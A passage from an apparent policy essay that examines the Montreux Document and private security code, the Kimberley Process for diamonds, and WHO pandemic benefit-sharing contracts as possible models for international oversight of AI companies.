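A private military company may have its headquarters in one country, work for the government of a second and carry weapons in a third. The Montreux Document, which a group of governments agreed on in 2008, sets out the duties that each of the three already had. The companies later signed their own code of conduct, and the US government required contractors to join the association that oversees it to qualify for some very large contracts.

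### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company working for the US State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square, a traffic circle in Baghdad. They killed 17 civilians, by the Iraqi government's count. Iraq could not try them, because an order left over from the American-led occupation gave foreign contractors immunity from its courts.

The United States had hired Blackwater and was also the company's home state. American law clearly let prosecutors charge contractors who worked for the Defense Department abroad, but lawyers argued for years about whether it also covered guards working for the State Department. A jury in Washington convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in December 2020.

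Only two governments were involved, and the one whose citizens had died had no say in the trial. Such cases are more complicated when the customer and the company come from different countries, because each government can claim that another government is responsible.

### Three kinds of state

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had started talks about private military companies in early 2006, before the shootings. Seventeen governments, including those of the United States, Iraq and China, adopted the Montreux Document by consensus on 17 September 2008. It covers companies that guard people and places, operate weapons systems, hold prisoners or train local forces during armed conflict.

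The document creates no new law. Its first part, reproduced in ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), restates governments' existing obligations under human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law of war). The second part lists 73 voluntary good practices.

| Kind of state | Which state this is | A duty it already has | One good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting state | The one that hires the company | Keep its own legal obligations when it outsources work, and never outsource tasks the law reserves for officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp | Put rules of conduct in the contract, with a right to end it if the company breaks them |
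| Territorial state | The one where the company operates | Take measures within its power to prevent and suppress violations there | Require an operating licence that expires and must be renewed |
| Home state | The one where the company is registered, or the one it is managed from if that is different | Take the same measures for companies of its nationality | Require permission to provide armed services abroad |

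The duties of contracting, territorial and home states overlap on purpose. All three must have laws to punish grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, and must search for suspects whatever their nationality. A contracting state cannot excuse its own inaction by saying the home state should have acted.

The Montreux Document follows the ordinary rules of state responsibility. A company's conduct is not attributed to a state just because the state hired it, but the guards' conduct is if the state takes them into its armed forces.

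The Montreux Document's definition of a home state would be useful for AI. If a company registered in a small, lenient country while its managers stayed in California, its home state would still be the United States. A recipient state might have duties too. If it hired an American company to run a model in a data centre on its own soil, it would be both the contracting and the territorial state, and under similar rules it would share responsibility for preventing misuse.

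Some early claims overstated what the document requires. Slater, reporting for swissinfo in 2008, quoted a speaker who said it clearly spelled out that companies must face trial either in the country concerned or in the contracting state. The text only recommends that governments address immunity when they negotiate agreements on contractors' legal status, so that victims have a remedy somewhere. Two governments could still agree to an arrangement like the one that protected Blackwater's guards from Iraqi courts.

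By April 2026, 61 states, the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe supported the document, according to *The Montreux Document*, a page kept by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). Support has grown slowly for a text that requires so little of governments. Ireland became the 51st state in November 2014, according to the FDFA's *Participating States of the Montreux Document*, so only ten more had joined more than 11 years later.

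### A code for the companies

Companies cannot formally join the Montreux Document because it is about the responsibilities of states. In November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. Their promises included limiting their use of force, vetting and training their guards, and giving people they harmed a fair way to complain. By June 2013, the code had 659 signatories.

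Signing the International Code of Conduct required almost nothing of companies, and at first nobody checked whether they kept their promises. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) was founded in Geneva in 2013 to do so. Companies, governments and civil society groups each hold four of the 12 seats on its board. Members pay fees and undergo audits and outside monitoring, and far fewer companies have joined than signed the code. At the end of October 2025, the association had 177 companies, of which 85 were certified, 22 were transitional members and 70 were affiliates, according to ICoCA (2025).

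To be certified by ICoCA, a company must first hold a certificate under a recognised management standard, such as the American PSC.1 or the international ISO 18788. Under a version of ICoCA's *The Articles of Association* written before late 2016, the association then certifies the company's "systems and policies" for three years. The certificate is evidence of how a company is organised, but it cannot guarantee how its guards will behave. It may also cover only part of the business. For example, the certificate that ICoCA (2025) issued to SGA Security, valid until September 2028, is for services in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda.

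Transitional members are not yet certified. The association admitted Uganda's NEC Security Services in August 2024 after reviewing its written policies and procedures, and the company has until the end of 2026 to earn certification, according to its certificate from ICoCA (2024). A customer who wants a certified company therefore can't rely on seeing the association's name on the company's website.

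Anyone who says a member company harmed them by breaching the code can complain to the association. Its staff first direct the person to a grievance procedure, often the company's own. If the person objects that this procedure is unfair or useless, the staff review it, and the board can recommend changes or mediation within a set time. The board can suspend or expel a company that does not cooperate or correct the problem, but it cannot order the company to pay compensation.

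The articles also let any three of the four company directors block most board decisions, because these need eight votes, including at least two from each of the three groups. Companies might not have joined on other terms, but complainants have some reason to doubt that the board will be severe with member companies.

### How purchasing rules made the code matter

Expulsion matters because customers such as the US State Department care about membership. The department hires armed guards for American diplomats through a programme called Worldwide Protective Services, and since 2013 it has required contractors in the programme to be certified by the association or affiliated with it, according to a case study by ICoCA.

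In 2020 the department invited bids for the programme's third round. Bidders had to confirm that they complied with PSC.1, and any subcontractor providing security also had to be a member of the association in good standing, according to a copy of the notice in SAM Daily (2020). The department expected to spend up to $15 billion over as long as ten years, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Worldwide Protective Services III*. No law required guard companies to join the association, but those that didn't could not compete for this money.

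Without the rule on subcontractors, a certified company could win a contract and pass the dangerous work to a cheaper company that had made no commitments.

The Defense Department's standard clause for security contractors in war zones and similar operations instead requires them to comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788 and to pass the requirement on to covered subcontractors, according to a 2016 rule on govinfo. Contractors must also give government investigators access to their guards and to relevant information after an incident. The clause does not require membership of the association, although the department said in 2014 that it would treat membership as a sign of compliance when choosing contractors, according to ICoCA.

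Switzerland, as a home state, instead requires by law that companies providing security services abroad from its territory sign up to the code. Some private customers in oil and mining now also ask their guards' employers to join the association, which hopes that more will.

More of the association's companies operate in Iraq, where American agencies spent heavily on private security, than in any other country. Most of the larger Iraqi security companies have joined. This fits the view that customers drive membership, though other features of the Iraqi market may also explain it.

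### Whether conduct improved

The association's own figures cannot settle this. In 2025 it received nine complaints against security companies, had seven active concerns about compliance, and expelled nobody. Nine complaints is very few for an association whose members and affiliates operate in 106 countries and territories. The low number might mean that guards behave well, but it might equally mean that people mistreated by guards have never heard of the association.

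An inspection in Tanzania shows the limits of what ICoCA can investigate. In April 2024, United Nations human rights experts sent a letter alleging abuses at Barrick's North Mara gold mine, where a certified company provided the guards. ICoCA staff visited that December and talked to guards, managers, police and local people. They found no credible evidence against the company. But their remit covered only private security, so they could not have investigated any abuses by police officers. ICoCA gave its detailed report to the company and Barrick.

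In ICoCA's research, surveys found harsh working conditions for guards in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and guards in South Africa reported low pay and long hours. ICoCA believes that badly treated guards are more likely to abuse others. Customers are partly to blame when they choose the cheapest bid, and the Montreux Document advises governments not to select companies on price alone. A government that requires certification but then hires the cheapest certified guards may undo some of the benefit of requiring it.

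The association has also had little money to check companies. It spent about 2 million Swiss francs in 2024 and had no more than ten full-time staff. Company fees supplied nearly two-fifths of its income. It ran a deficit, and its reserves fell by more than half, to about 236,000 francs. The US government was relying on the association to screen companies for contracts worth billions, but its contribution dropped from about 201,000 francs in 2023 to 108,000 in 2024. The association did not list the United States among its government funders for 2025.

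These records show that many companies adopted written policies, audits and complaint procedures, but not whether civilians are safer. To find that out, researchers would have to compare certified and uncertified companies doing similar work in similar places, using incident reports that the companies did not write.

### Wagner and the companies that stayed out

Critics of voluntary rules point to Wagner, the Russian group that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries and was repeatedly accused of killing and torturing civilians. Wagner never joined the association, and Russia was not among the 17 governments that drafted the Montreux Document. The group's main customers were the Russian state and governments that wanted fighters without Western conditions, so an American purchasing rule could not constrain it.

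Defenders can reply that Part One of the document restates law that binds Russia whether or not it supports the text. President Putin said in June 2023 that the Russian state had fully financed Wagner. As with the contras, funding alone would not make Russia responsible for Wagner's conduct, but directing or controlling an operation would. The document also gives other governments an agreed standard for criticising Russia, and the association gives responsible customers a way to avoid the worst companies.

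This reply is legally sound, but in practice both the Montreux Document and the code depend on a home state or customer that wants to restrain the company. Wagner was useful to the Russian government because it operated without such restraint. A state outside an AI agreement could use one of its AI developers in the same way and publicly deny responsibility for what the company did.

Some governments have long wanted a treaty. In 2010 United Nations experts proposed a convention that would have barred states from outsourcing certain functions, including combat and interrogation. That year the UN Human Rights Council set up a group of governments to consider binding rules, though the United States and Britain voted against it. A new group, set up in 2017, was told to draft an international framework without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. In 2024 its members were still discussing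 a draft.

Even the voluntary association has only eight government members: Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and Uruguay. Iraq, where many of the companies work, is not a member. In October 2025 the government directors came from Switzerland, the United States and Britain, and the fourth government seat was vacant. Civil society groups from countries where guards operate have seats, but the governments of those countries have had little part in running the system. Recipient states should expect a similarly small role if they leave AI companies and their home states to design the oversight.

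### Contract terms for AI companies

A government that buys a lot of AI could copy the State Department by considering only developers that have let outside experts test their models, reported serious accidents, and bound their subcontractors to do the same. It could also make bidding conditional on the voluntary pledges that AI companies have signed. None of this would need a treaty, and the purchasing department might not need a new statute.

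Purchasing rules are less suited to delivering benefits. The government could require bidders to reserve some computing power for recipient states, but a bidder would probably add the cost to its price, so the government's taxpayers would be paying for foreign aid through the defence or health budget. The recipient states would also have no contract with the company. If it failed to deliver, only the government could penalise it, and the government might decide that keeping its supplier was more important. Recipient states that bought access together could write their own terms and enforce them directly, if they could spend enough to interest the company.

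The State Department could choose among many guard companies, but only a few companies make frontier models. A government that depends on one of these few cannot easily threaten to switch to another. In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court over the punishment that followed.

The customer also has no leverage over companies that do not want its business. DeepSeek does not need Pentagon contracts, so it can publish a model for anyone to download without meeting American purchasing conditions.

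## Diamond traders and the Kimberley Process

The State Department could influence guard companies because it was a large customer, whereas diamond traders face pressure from nearly every country where they could legally sell. In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone partly funded their wars with rough (uncut) diamonds. Southern African diamond producers met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 to discuss how to keep these diamonds off the market, and the resulting certification scheme has run since January 2003. It has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant, according to the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face*.

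The scheme is a set of recommendations, not a treaty. In its core document, *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008, as reproduced in British legislation), the governments that drew it up "recommend" its provisions and say what each participant "should" do. Participants then pass their own laws, such as an EU regulation and the American Clean Diamond Trade Act. A trader who ships stones without a certificate breaks those laws.

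A government that neglects its controls risks losing the right to trade with the other participants. This threat is serious because an excluded country could not legally sell rough stones in India. India cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, its commerce secretary said in Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026).

### From the mine to the importer

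Suppose a digger in Sierra Leone sells a stone to a dealer, who sells it in a parcel with others to an exporter in Freetown. Under the Kimberley Process, the government should have internal controls that keep conflict diamonds out of the parcel, but it largely designs these itself. The core document only recommends licensing diggers and dealers and making them keep sales records for five years. A smuggler can most easily slip in foreign stones during these early sales, before the firmer export rules apply.

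The exporter takes the parcel to a government office. According to guidance from the Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry standards body, officials there check where the stones came from, seal them in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate that is hard to forge. When the parcel reaches Antwerp, Belgian officials must require a valid certificate and confirm its arrival to Freetown. The core document also recommends that they inspect the seals, open the container and compare the contents with the certificate. If the parcel passes through a third country, officials there need only make sure that nobody opens it.

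Members of the Kimberley Process, such as Sierra Leone and Belgium, must ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it. Without this ban, a smuggler could take stones to a country with no controls and sell them from there.

Customs officers in Antwerp can confirm that a parcel is the one that left Freetown, but not that its stones were mined in Sierra Leone. The Kimberley Process acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on a way to trace an individual stone, so it relies on paperwork. Trading centres make the stones' origin harder to establish by combining stones from several countries into parcels of "mixed origin".

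In November 2026, the United Arab Emirates presented its first digital certificate, which officials can verify by scanning a code. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that it accompanies the compulsory paper version. The code makes forgery harder, but a genuine certificate can still give a false origin for the stones. The developers hope to link later versions to independently verified data on origin.

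### Warranties and observers

Government certificates cover only rough diamonds. For polished stones, buyers depend on the System of Warranties, launched in 2002 by the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the Kimberley Process. Sellers of rough and polished diamonds guarantee on every invoice that the stones are conflict free. Independent auditors are supposed to check companies' records, and the industry sets its own penalties.

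A jeweller may base the guarantee on a written one from the supplier, who may have relied on the previous seller in the same way. If the first seller lied, every later seller can repeat the false claim in good faith. But the invoices leave a trail that investigators can follow, unlike spoken assurances.

Civil society groups and the industry attend meetings as observers and can join visits to check how a country is applying the rules, but only governments make decisions. A review mission also needs the consent of the country under suspicion. Everyone involved should keep compliance matters strictly confidential, which is awkward for campaigners because their main power is publicity.

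Local researchers may take much greater risks than foreign observers. In June 2010 Zimbabwean police arrested Farai Maguwu, who had been documenting abuses in the Marange diamond fields, soon after he met the Kimberley Process monitor. They held him for more than a month.

### The trade waiver

The ban on trade with countries outside the diamond scheme conflicted with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods. Under the GATT, members must generally treat one another's goods equally and may not simply prohibit imports or exports. Several of the countries outside the scheme belonged to the WTO and could have brought a complaint.

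Eleven WTO members, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, asked for a waiver to remove the legal doubt, according to Rediff (2003). The WTO justified the waiver by citing the "extraordinary humanitarian nature" of the problem, according to an Associated Press report carried by the jewellery trade magazine JCK. Bush (2003) told Congress in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Waiver Certification* that the WTO had adopted the waiver on 15 May 2003, backdated to 1 January. The waiver suspended three GATT provisions for bans on trade with non-participants until the end of 2006. Any other WTO member could use it by giving notice.

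Some trade lawyers thought the waiver was unnecessary because the GATT already has exceptions for security and public morals. But a government relying on those exceptions might have had to defend its ban before a WTO panel, and Congress wanted more certainty. The American diamond law stays in effect only while the President certifies that a waiver, or a binding UN Security Council decision, is in force. WTO members have therefore had to keep renewing the waiver, and another request for an extension was on the agenda in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024).

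### Congo and Marange

The Kimberley Process imposed its first major penalty on the Republic of Congo, the smaller of the two Congos. A review mission in 2004 found that the country was exporting far more diamonds than its mines could have produced, and officials could not explain where the rest came from. The Kimberley Process removed Congo from its list of participants on 9 July 2004 and readmitted it in 2007, after the government had improved its controls. The exclusion also stopped honest Congolese dealers from exporting legally, because participants cannot exempt individual companies from the trade ban.

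Zimbabwe was much harder to punish. Thousands of people rushed to dig in the Marange fields after a diamond discovery there in 2006. In late 2008 the army drove them out and killed more than 200, according to Human Rights Watch. Soldiers then forced local people to dig for them, and smugglers sold stones across the border in Mozambique, which was outside the scheme.

The killings did not make these stones conflict diamonds under the Kimberley Process, which defines the term as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. Zimbabwe's soldiers served a recognised government. Other participants could still act against Zimbabwe for smuggling and poor controls, and in 2009 a review mission recommended suspending the country for at least six months.

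At their meeting that November, the participants instead agreed on a work plan that required a monitor to approve exports from Marange. They argued for two years over when normal exports could resume. In June 2011 the scheme's chair, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, declared that normal exports could resume, but Western governments denied there was a consensus. A compromise on 1 November let exports continue from mines that met the requirements.

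Global Witness, a campaign group whose investigations had helped create the scheme, left it on 5 December 2011 over the Marange decision and weak responses to smuggling from Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela. Supporters of the compromise argued that a complete ban would have sent the stones to smugglers and left nobody supervising the fields. They had a point, since stones had leaked out throughout the dispute. But Zimbabwe learned that a government with enough allies could avoid suspension even after inspectors had recommended it.

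### How much of the trade is clean

In a fact sheet from about 2008, the U.S. Department of State credited the Kimberley Process with covering more than 99 per cent of world diamond production. This means only that nearly all diamonds came from participating countries. The Kimberley Process itself makes a stronger claim, that conflict diamonds are now less than 0.1 per cent of production. allAfrica's *Liberian Diamond Sector Under Global Scrutiny* gives an estimate of 15 per cent for their share of trade in the 1990s, although the industry's estimate at the time was about 4 per cent.

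The scheme does not account for all of the fall, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme began. The Kimberley Process reports that Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports have grown a hundredfold since then, but they started from almost nothing, and peace would have helped legal exporters anyway. Certificates probably did bring more stones into official channels, where governments can tax them, but it is hard to say how many.

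The current figure also depends heavily on the definition of a conflict diamond. In November 2024 participants lifted an embargo on the Central African Republic, imposed in 2013 after rebels overthrew its government. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* reports that this left no diamonds anywhere that the scheme classed as conflict diamonds. Yet a month earlier, the International Crisis Group had reported that rebels were still fighting in many rural areas. *Kimberley Process* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls Russia's stones "blood diamonds" that fund the invasion of Ukraine and puts them at about a third of world production. If the definition covered them, the share of conflict diamonds would be hundreds of times larger than the Kimberley Process claims.

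Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled diamonds. United Nations experts estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, out of the Central African Republic since the embargo began. The embargo reduced legal income without stopping the trade. Liberia's deputy mines minister named cross-border smuggling as a risk when a review team visited in March 2026 for the country's first full review since 2013.

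### The definition that nobody can change

Participants tried and failed to widen the definition in New Delhi in 2019 and in Gaborone in 2022. In May 2025 African producers proposed wording that seemed to have a better chance. It added violence by militias, mercenaries, private military companies and other non-state groups, so it could have covered a company like Wagner. Civil society groups had pressed for more than eight years for the phrase "systematic or widespread violence" and were relieved to see it in the text, according to the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025).

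At the November 2025 meeting in Dubai, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected the proposal because it did not cover violence by governments, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). Thirty countries had supported it, but any change to the core document requires consensus. African producers said wording about state violence would threaten their sovereignty. Ukraine also appealed to sovereignty, asking how one participant could use diamond money to attack another.

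The World Diamond Council accused the opponents of choosing "politics over people". Its own position had shifted, since Rapaport reported that an earlier council proposal had covered public security forces. The 2025 text would have been an improvement, and Western governments rejected it in favor of a broader one that Russia could have blocked. But they had a reason to refuse. Hans Merket, a researcher in the civil society coalition, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition while the scheme certified Russian diamonds as conflict free.

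Russia has also used the consensus rule. Britain accused it of abusing the rule to block discussion of the war in Ukraine (*UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai*, 2024). By then, the EU and the rest of the G7 had banned Russian diamonds through their own sanctions, so a Russian stone can have a valid Kimberley certificate and still be illegal to import into Belgium.

Even routine decisions can fail. Israel blocked Qatar's bid to chair the scheme, and the Dubai meeting ended without a chair for 2026. India later took the post. The definition had still not changed when the next annual meeting opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026. The World Diamond Council's new president told the delegates, "We need a decision on two words," according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*.

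Deciding by consensus helped create the scheme. Producers might not have joined if importing countries could outvote them, and a ban on trade with outsiders is powerful only when there are few outsiders. IMPACT, a research group that works on natural resources, nevertheless considers the scheme a poor model for other minerals. According to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform*, the group points out that other sectors now make companies, rather than governments, responsible for checking their supplies.

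### What a certificate for AI would certify

Most AI companies also need foreign customers, so governments that together controlled a large part of the market could demand a great deal by threatening to ban imports of the companies' products. But the Kimberley certificate works, as far as it does, because customs officials can weigh a parcel of diamonds, check its seal and open it. AI chips could be shipped with similar certificates. Online access to a model doesn't pass through customs, though, so governments would have to order network operators to block uncertified models.

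A certificate could identify a file of model weights exactly by its digital fingerprint, which is not possible with a diamond. However, training the model even a little further would change the fingerprint, so the certificate would no longer match. Governments would also have to decide whether to certify products built on a model. If they certified only the model, a company could sell an uncertified one abroad inside a medical or accounting program, much as polished diamonds cross borders without a Kimberley certificate.

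WTO members would probably treat much of this trade as services, which come under a separate agreement from the GATT. A waiver like the one for diamonds would not cover it, so governments would need a new waiver or would have to rely on the security exception.

Voting rules would matter even more for AI than they do for diamonds, because AI changes faster. If every member had to approve a new safety test, one government could block it to protect its own company, and certificates would continue to rely on tests that were out of date for the newest models. Members could instead let a large majority update the tests and bar an accused state from voting on its own case. But the United States and China, home to most of the leading companies, might refuse to join on those terms.

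## Vaccine makers and the World Health Organization's benefit-sharing contracts

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). For about 50 years, countries had given flu samples to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. The laboratories identified new strains and passed them to vaccine manufacturers for free.

Indonesia complained that developing countries gave virus samples away and then could not afford the vaccines made from them. It reportedly acted after an Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had supplied. WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without asking the countries that supplied the originals, according to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*.

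Indonesia withheld samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing in September. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* calls the refusal "potentially dangerous for global public health", since scientists study fresh samples to see how the virus is changing. Bird flu had hit Indonesia hard, so the refusal put its own people at risk too. But many developing countries supported it, and WHO's members had to start negotiating a new system. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes how they were still negotiating in 2009, when H1N1 swine flu spread around the world and poorer countries again worried about getting vaccines.

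Shashikant reported from the talks that the negotiators finally agreed in the early hours of 16 April 2011. WHO's 194 member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on 24 May.

### What a manufacturer signs

The Framework covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not ordinary seasonal flu. Governments are expected to share samples quickly with WHO's network. Any company or university outside the network that receives a sample must sign a contract with WHO. Each shipment carries a notice of this requirement, and a public online system records where the samples go, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*.

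The contracts are legally binding, even though the Framework is not a treaty. As in seabed mining, the company owes its duties directly to an international body. A company that makes vaccines or antiviral medicines must choose at least two of the six options in WHO's model contract.

| Option | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| A1 | "Donate at least 10% of real time pandemic vaccine production to WHO" |
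| A2 | Reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO "at affordable prices" |
| A3 | Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine |
| A4 | Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices |
| A5 | License its technology and know-how to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties |
| A6 | License its patents and other intellectual property free of royalties to those manufacturers, or to WHO, which can pass the licences on |

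"Real time" means that WHO receives its share as the factory produces the vaccine, rather than after the company has served everyone else. The 10 per cent is not fixed, because a footnote lets WHO negotiate anything from 5 to 20 per cent. A company could also choose A2 and A5 and donate nothing. Makers of other products, such as test kits, need to choose only one option from a different list, and universities only have to consider contributing.

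The model contract does not define "affordable". It also leaves liability, termination, governing law and the acceptable reasons for non-delivery to be negotiated in each contract. A company that is short of vaccine in a pandemic will look in those clauses for a reason not to deliver. Unresolved disputes go to binding arbitration, but under conditions both sides must agree on.

### Who has signed, and what they pledged

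WHO signed its first contract with a vaccine manufacturer in October 2012. According to WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017), only four of the world's 32 flu vaccine manufacturers had signed by September 2016: GlaxoSmithKline, Sanofi Pasteur, the Serum Institute of India and China National Biotec Group. WHO expected these four together to donate or reserve 350 million doses in a pandemic, or 7 to 10 per cent of what the world could produce.

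A later WHO count lists 15 contracts with vaccine and antiviral manufacturers, two with large makers of diagnostic tests and 76 with research institutions. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, from 2026, puts the total at more than 100 contracts and the vaccine WHO had secured at about 11 per cent of future pandemic production.

The share has therefore grown much less than the number of signatories, although the two estimates may not be strictly comparable. WHO began with the largest manufacturers, and the 2016 reviewers already saw diminishing returns from pursuing the rest. A small company that sells only in its own country has little reason to seek the WHO approval that United Nations agencies require before they accept a vaccine. Its government may also have contracted to buy every dose the company can make.

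Pledges can shrink as well. By 2016 manufacturers had pledged to donate two million courses of antiviral medicine and reserve another eight million for WHO to buy. The 2026 total is at most five million. WHO and the manufacturers review each contract at least every four years and can renegotiate it.

Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, has no such contract because it doesn't use the samples. It has donated medicine since 2005, although WHO had no means of requiring it to. WHO's stockpile held about five million courses in October 2016.

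### The annual payment

Companies that use WHO's laboratory network are also supposed to contribute a combined $28 million a year, according to WHO's *Influenza* (2024). Most of it goes to strengthening laboratories, disease surveillance and planning in countries where these are weak. WHO keeps a small part for the next flu pandemic. It has collected $350 million so far and used the money to support work in 86 countries.

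This payment is not legally binding, and if a company refuses to pay, WHO can do little more than negotiate and embarrass it publicly. Even so, companies had paid 96 per cent of what they owed for 2013 and 2014 when the reviewers checked. The reviewers credited this to the industry's part in designing the formula. It must also have helped that $28 million is very little for an industry that includes some of the world's largest drug companies.

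Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the Framework the world's "first and only functioning" system of its kind for public health. The payments do function, but nobody knows whether companies would deliver the vaccines, because there has been no flu pandemic since the companies signed the contracts. The contracts did not apply to Covid-19 because it was not flu, and poorer countries had to rely on donations, their own purchases and COVAX, a new international buying programme.

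### Why a signed contract might not produce vaccine

A flu vaccine factory cannot make seasonal and pandemic vaccine at the same time, so somebody has to decide when to switch. Switching too early may lead to more deaths from seasonal flu, and switching too late delays the pandemic vaccine for everyone. Before starting on WHO's share of the pandemic vaccine, manufacturers may also have to finish seasonal orders that governments have already paid for.

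The government of the country where the factory is located can also stop the doses from leaving. The 2016 reviewers recommended asking countries with vaccine factories to commit to letting manufacturers release WHO's share as they produce it. A government can keep this commitment by itself, and without it the manufacturer may be unable to keep its own promise. Anthropic's foreign customers had the same problem in June 2026.

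WHO's main sanction is to cut a company off from new samples. Some companies had received samples and then delayed signing or made unreasonable offers. In October 2015, WHO's advisers recommended responding with a series of steps, from reminders up to talks with the company's government and senior managers. WHO would suspend samples only if these steps failed. By the time of the review, this approach had helped negotiations with two manufacturers.

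The sanction works best as a threat before a pandemic. During one, WHO would hardly want to stop a capable manufacturer from making vaccine, and a suspension would do little to a company that already had the virus. Arbitration could easily take longer than the months when vaccine is scarcest.

### Twenty per cent of production

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty covering pandemics of any kind, on 20 May 2025. Article 12 creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System, which is meant to put sharing pathogens and sharing benefits on an "equal footing". Developing countries had particularly wanted a fixed share of each participating manufacturer's production, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025).

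Under binding contracts, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20 per cent of their real-time production during a pandemic. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their production and sell the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices, as the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* explains.

Suppose a factory makes 100 million doses of a new vaccine a month and its owner has agreed to supply WHO with the full 20 per cent. WHO receives 20 million doses a month, at least 10 million of them free. The owner can sell the other 80 million to anyone. If people need two doses each, WHO's share is enough for 10 million people a month.

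The cost to the company depends on the prices. If it normally charges $10 a dose and the affordable price is $3, selling everything at the normal price would bring in $1 billion a month. Under the contract it earns $800 million from its other customers and $30 million from WHO, so it gives up $170 million a month. It might recover some of that by charging richer governments more.

A percentage is especially useful to poorer countries at the beginning of a pandemic. If the factory makes only 5 million doses in its first month, WHO still gets 1 million that month. Had the company promised 240 million doses by the end of the year, it could have served its best-paying customers first and delivered WHO's doses in December. The same factory might provide much less under the 2011 Framework. A company that negotiated the minimum of 5 per cent for both A1 and A2 would owe 10 million doses a month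 at full production, half of them free.

But the 20 per cent applies only to manufacturers that take part. If those companies make 60 per cent of the world's vaccine, WHO will get 12 per cent of the total. The figure is also a target, and the contracts will have to specify whether a company that misses it has breached the contract.

### The unfinished annex

Those details belong in an annex that governments have not finished. They cannot begin to ratify the Agreement until they adopt the annex, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a series of reports for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave the negotiators another year. They met again in July, September and November, and reaffirmed that they intend to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member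 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Much of the disagreement concerns genetic sequences. A sequence is a text file of a virus's genetic code, and scientists can design some vaccines from it without handling the virus, as companies began doing for Covid-19 in January 2020. The 2011 contracts apply to companies that receive physical samples, so a company that needed only a published sequence could avoid signing one. The 2016 reviewers warned that the Framework would remain relevant only if governments quickly clarified how it treats sequence data.

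Developing countries want users of the new system to register and accept standard contracts that WHO can enforce. Otherwise, they argue, they would have to hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from it. If a company can download a sequence anonymously, WHO may not know whom to ask for its share. Standard terms would also make it harder for powerful companies to negotiate weaker obligations.

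Developed countries have pressed for rapid, in some proposals anonymous, pathogen sharing and have resisted making users sign such contracts, according to the Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. They present this as a matter of urgency, flexibility and pragmatism. If laboratories hesitate over a contract at the start of an outbreak, fewer of them will be looking for a treatment. In its *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026), IFPMA, the main drug industry federation, also sees a shift away from open access to data, which it thinks could undermine the scientific response to outbreaks.

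The argument about speed is stronger against complicated contracts than against registration. GISAID, a widely used database of flu and Covid-19 sequences, already requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. A company's lawyers might take weeks to approve a promise to supply 20 per cent of its production, but a scientist can register with a database much faster. The annex could let researchers register immediately and require a supply contract only when a company starts to develop a product for sale.

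The two sides also disagree about how much companies should provide. Developing countries want licences for other manufacturers, payments linked to companies' revenue, and a share of products during health emergencies that have not yet become pandemics. According to Health Policy Watch's *Africa Asserts Itself as WHO Pandemic Agreement Talks Resume*, one participant in the July talks replied that supply had rarely been the problem, and that financing, regulation and delivery had caused the delays. Supplies were scarce in the first year of Covid-19 vaccination, though the participant may be right about many other outbreaks.

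By July the positions had moved somewhat closer. The Africa Group proposed a "federated" system and the European Union a "hybrid" one. Both would use a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, include existing sequence databases and require legally binding contracts. Buder reports that they still differed over where to keep samples and data, on what conditions to share them, how to treat sequences that are already public, and when a user's obligations should begin. The last point could determine how much the contracts are worth. An obligation that begins when a company downloads a sequence is hard to avoid if WHO knows who downloaded it. If the obligation begins only when the company sells a product, somebody may have to prove which sequence the company used.

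### Enforcing the duty when companies sell

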